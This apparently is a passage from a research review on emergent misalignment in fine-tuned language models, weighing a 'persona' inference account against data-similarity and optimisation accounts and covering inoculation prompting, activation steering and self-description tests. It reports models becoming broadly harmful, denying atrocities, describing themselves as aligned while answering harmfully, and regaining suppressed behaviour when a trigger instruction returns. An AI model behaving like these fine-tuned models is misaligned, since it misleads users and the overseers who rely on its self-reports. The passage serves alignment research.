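Zhang and colleagues searched for narrower solutions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved much better on other subjects. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell.

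However, a model can learn most of the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of open models at intervals during fine-tuning on insecure code. In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the last copy without a significant increase in misalignment had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task. They could not save such copies of GPT-4o, but lowering its learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of its performance on the task. Together with Zhang and colleagues' results, this suggests that broad misalignment mostly comes from continuing to reduce the training loss after the model has largely learned the task.

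A solution that is easier to learn acts like a hypothesis with a higher prior probability. This is a good prior only if easier solutions also tend to be the right ones. Ease of learning is not itself evidence about the Assistant's character, just as the prominence of a shortcut feature is not evidence that it predicts the label.

### Inoculation prompting

If the persona account is right, developers who have to train on bad behavior can limit the damage by making the behavior less informative about the Assistant. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction to produce the behavior to the training prompts. Wichers and colleagues and, separately, Tan and colleagues described the method in 2025. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3% in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

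The account also predicts that instructions inoculate better when they elicit the behavior more strongly. Suppose a malicious Assistant would write insecure code 80% of the time. If an instruction gets a helpful Assistant to do so 8% of the time, each example of insecure code still favors malice by 10 to 1. If it gets a helpful Assistant to do so 80% of the time, the examples no longer favor malice. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Wichers and colleagues found the predicted correlation.

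A simpler explanation is that a model already inclined to produce the behavior has less to learn from the examples. Nadaf tested this by examining the first training step of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. An inoculating instruction reduced the step's push toward misaligned answers on other subjects, while a scrambled instruction of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. The inoculating instruction changed the step's direction rather than only shrinking it, which favors the persona account. However, Nadaf did not check whether the difference lasted until the end of training.

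An inoculated model has still learned how to respond when the instruction is present, so restoring the instruction should bring the behavior back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) confirms this with models fine-tuned on data that led them to identify as Adolf Hitler. One inoculating instruction was to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. Without a system prompt, these models never identified as Hitler, but with the instruction they did so 90% of the time.

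Another result from that paper is harder to explain as an inference about character. After training with a different instruction, which mentioned adopting an unexpected character, a request to "Adopt a HHH LLM character" increased misalignment. HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless, so this request should have reduced it. Perhaps it worked as a reminder of the training instruction. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did.

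### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf compares two explanations of emergent misalignment. In one, the model treats bad training data as evidence about the data's author and revises a representation of the author that it uses on every subject. In the other, broad misalignment is a by-product of optimization, because some changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behavior. Only the first explanation requires the model to have a shared representation of character before fine-tuning.

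Nadaf had the Qwen model process identical responses under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. For each of four subjects, the differences in the model's internal activations defined a small set of directions, or subspace. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513, compared with an expected 0.00078 for random subspaces.

Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

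The removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior, which fell from 90% to 0%. Removing the directions may have made the model unable to portray any bad character, so the result does not show that the broad behavior depends on an inference from the narrow one. Adding the directions is better evidence that a representation of character can cause misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect. Strengthening a single feature, which normally responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an evil version of itself, made up to 62% of one model's answers misaligned. These experiments show that such representations can control behavior, but not that fine-tuning changes them by the amount the evidence justifies.

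The persona account also implies that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects should strengthen the broad conclusion, because harmful medical advice is evidence against a character who is harmful only in code. Misaligned answers gained slightly more probability when Nadaf trained one model on four subjects than when the changes from four separately trained models were added together. But the result reversed when the measure also included changes in the probability of good answers. Of the answers the models generated, 26.9% were misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the support for this prediction is weak.

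### Results the account can accommodate

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to misalignment. Many of the documents they found were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did.

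The persona account can explain this after the fact, since an answer in the Assistant's voice is evidence about the Assistant, while a story about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is one. The difference might instead come from the phrasing of model-written text. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence against this, because human answers from an online chemistry forum did cause broad misalignment in their experiments.

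Misaligned models also describe themselves inconsistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model which of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, it resembled. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, the model chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. After training on insecure code, legal advice or security advice, it always chose the aligned system, although it still gave many harmful answers. When shown one of its own harmful answers and an alternative, the model trained on insecure code picked its own as the more likely response only 14% of the time.

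A malicious character might admit its malice or lie about it, so the persona account is compatible with both patterns. For the account to predict which pattern will occur, it would have to specify in advance which data imply an honest villain and which imply a deceptive one. Weckauff and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some data sets change the traits behind harmful behavior without changing those behind self-description.

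Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that similarity to the training data explains emergent misalignment without any appeal to characters. Before fine-tuning, they took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured how far the model's representation of each was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts tended to get less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. This figure is optimistic because it comes from the layer with the strongest correlation and because they averaged the scores of similar prompts. Still, the pattern appeared in many layers. It did not appear when they prompted a model to act evil, which suggests that fine-tuning does not cause a complete switch to an evil character.

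A Bayesian learner could show the same gradient if it considered characters that differ in how broadly they are harmful. Suppose it gives equal probability to characters who are harmful only in code, in all technical matters, in all advice, and in everything. It would then put the probability of harm at 100% in code, 75% in other technical matters, 50% in other advice and 25% elsewhere. But this account can't predict anything until someone specifies how similar the subjects are, and Li and colleagues' distance already provides that without the characters.

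The bird-name experiments raise a similar issue. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to give archaic bird names to a user called Michael. When later prompts on other subjects mentioned Michael, 8.1% of the answers were 19th-century in character. Adding examples in which the model gave modern bird names to other users raised the share to 71.9%.

They explain the increase with a regression that fits the data with the smallest possible weights. Let a be the weight on being asked about birds and b the weight on the name Michael. If the bird question is three times as strong a signal as the name, the archaic examples require 3a + b = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the name has little effect by itself. The added examples contain the bird question without the archaic answer, which requires 3a = 0. Then b = 1, so the name has ten times its earlier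 effect.

Preferring small weights is equivalent to putting a Gaussian prior on them, so this explanation is Bayesian too. But its hypotheses are about which features of a prompt predict the answer, and it doesn't need the idea of a character. It also doesn't explain why the name would bring out a 19th-century persona on every subject instead of only archaic bird names.

### Results that count against it

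Zhang and colleagues used two sets of chemistry answers, the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers to the same questions. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as the persona account predicts, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Good chemistry answers are not evidence of malice, so some of the effect must have another cause, such as the loss of earlier safety training.

The timing also doesn't fit a simple Bayesian learner. In the table of three characters, examples of insecure code don't change the ratio between the probabilities of the narrow and broad characters, so broad misalignment should rise in step with insecure coding as the helpful character loses probability. But in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, a model had learned 93% of the coding task by the eighth training step, while its alignment had hardly changed. Its alignment then fell sharply, although more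 examples of the same kind should not have raised the broad character's probability so much relative to the narrow one's.

Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested on insecure code, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. This may be partly because smaller models have learned too little about people to make the inference. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Vetter and colleagues got misalignment rates of 17% to 35% from four models with at most 27 billion parameters, using subtly harmful medical, legal and security data.

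The security-course comparison is the best evidence that intent matters, but Nadaf could not reproduce its result in the 14-billion-parameter model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version framed as educational. The first training step did push slightly harder toward misaligned answers with the insecure version, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two versions shared, and ordinary chat data gave a similar push.

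The format of the training data matters more than it should if the model is judging character. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Yet bad medical advice is about as good a sign of malice in a computer program as in a conversation. Similarity between the training data and the test questions, which are conversational, explains the difference more easily.

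Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at portraying other characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, a measure of how consistent each character's repeated answers were fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code.

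If fine-tuning had changed only which character the model plays as the Assistant, the model would play other characters as well as before. Most of the loss of consistency also occurred with secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning probably caused much of it. But insecure code caused a further loss that a change of Assistant doesn't explain. This further loss does not seem to be a general loss of ability, since the models did about as well as before on a knowledge test.

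Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that fine-tuning can change how a model represents facts. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. The average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. When they fine-tuned a Llama model to play historical figures, the scores of false claims those people would have believed rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the model, the scores of false claims such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The misaligned model also defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the models playing historical figures. The comparison is not exact because the two sets of claims were different. But if fine-tuning had changed only which character the misaligned model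 was playing, its representation of the facts should have changed little, as happened with the historical figures.

The order of training seems to matter too. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models can repeatedly become misaligned and realigned as researchers switch between bad and good data. As with Brown and Young's agents, this would be rational only if the learner expected change, in this case to the Assistant's character.

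### A test with likelihoods measured in advance

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that researchers cannot yet test the explanations against one another, because they have supported each one with different models, data and training methods. Their study applied one procedure to eight models and 13 data sets, and measured eight kinds of bad behavior. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. This is consistent with the persona account, since different data may suggest different characters, but the account should also predict the differences.

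Researchers could make such predictions without fitting the likelihoods afterward, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. Before fine-tuning a model, they could measure how probable each training answer is when the prompt describes a helpful assistant, a malicious one, or one that is harmful only in the subject of the training data. The ratios between these probabilities would estimate the evidence for each character, and researchers could use them to predict which data sets will cause broad misalignment and what kind of misalignment each will cause. If these predictions were no better than those from Li and colleagues' distance measure, researchers would have little reason to describe the result as an inference about character.
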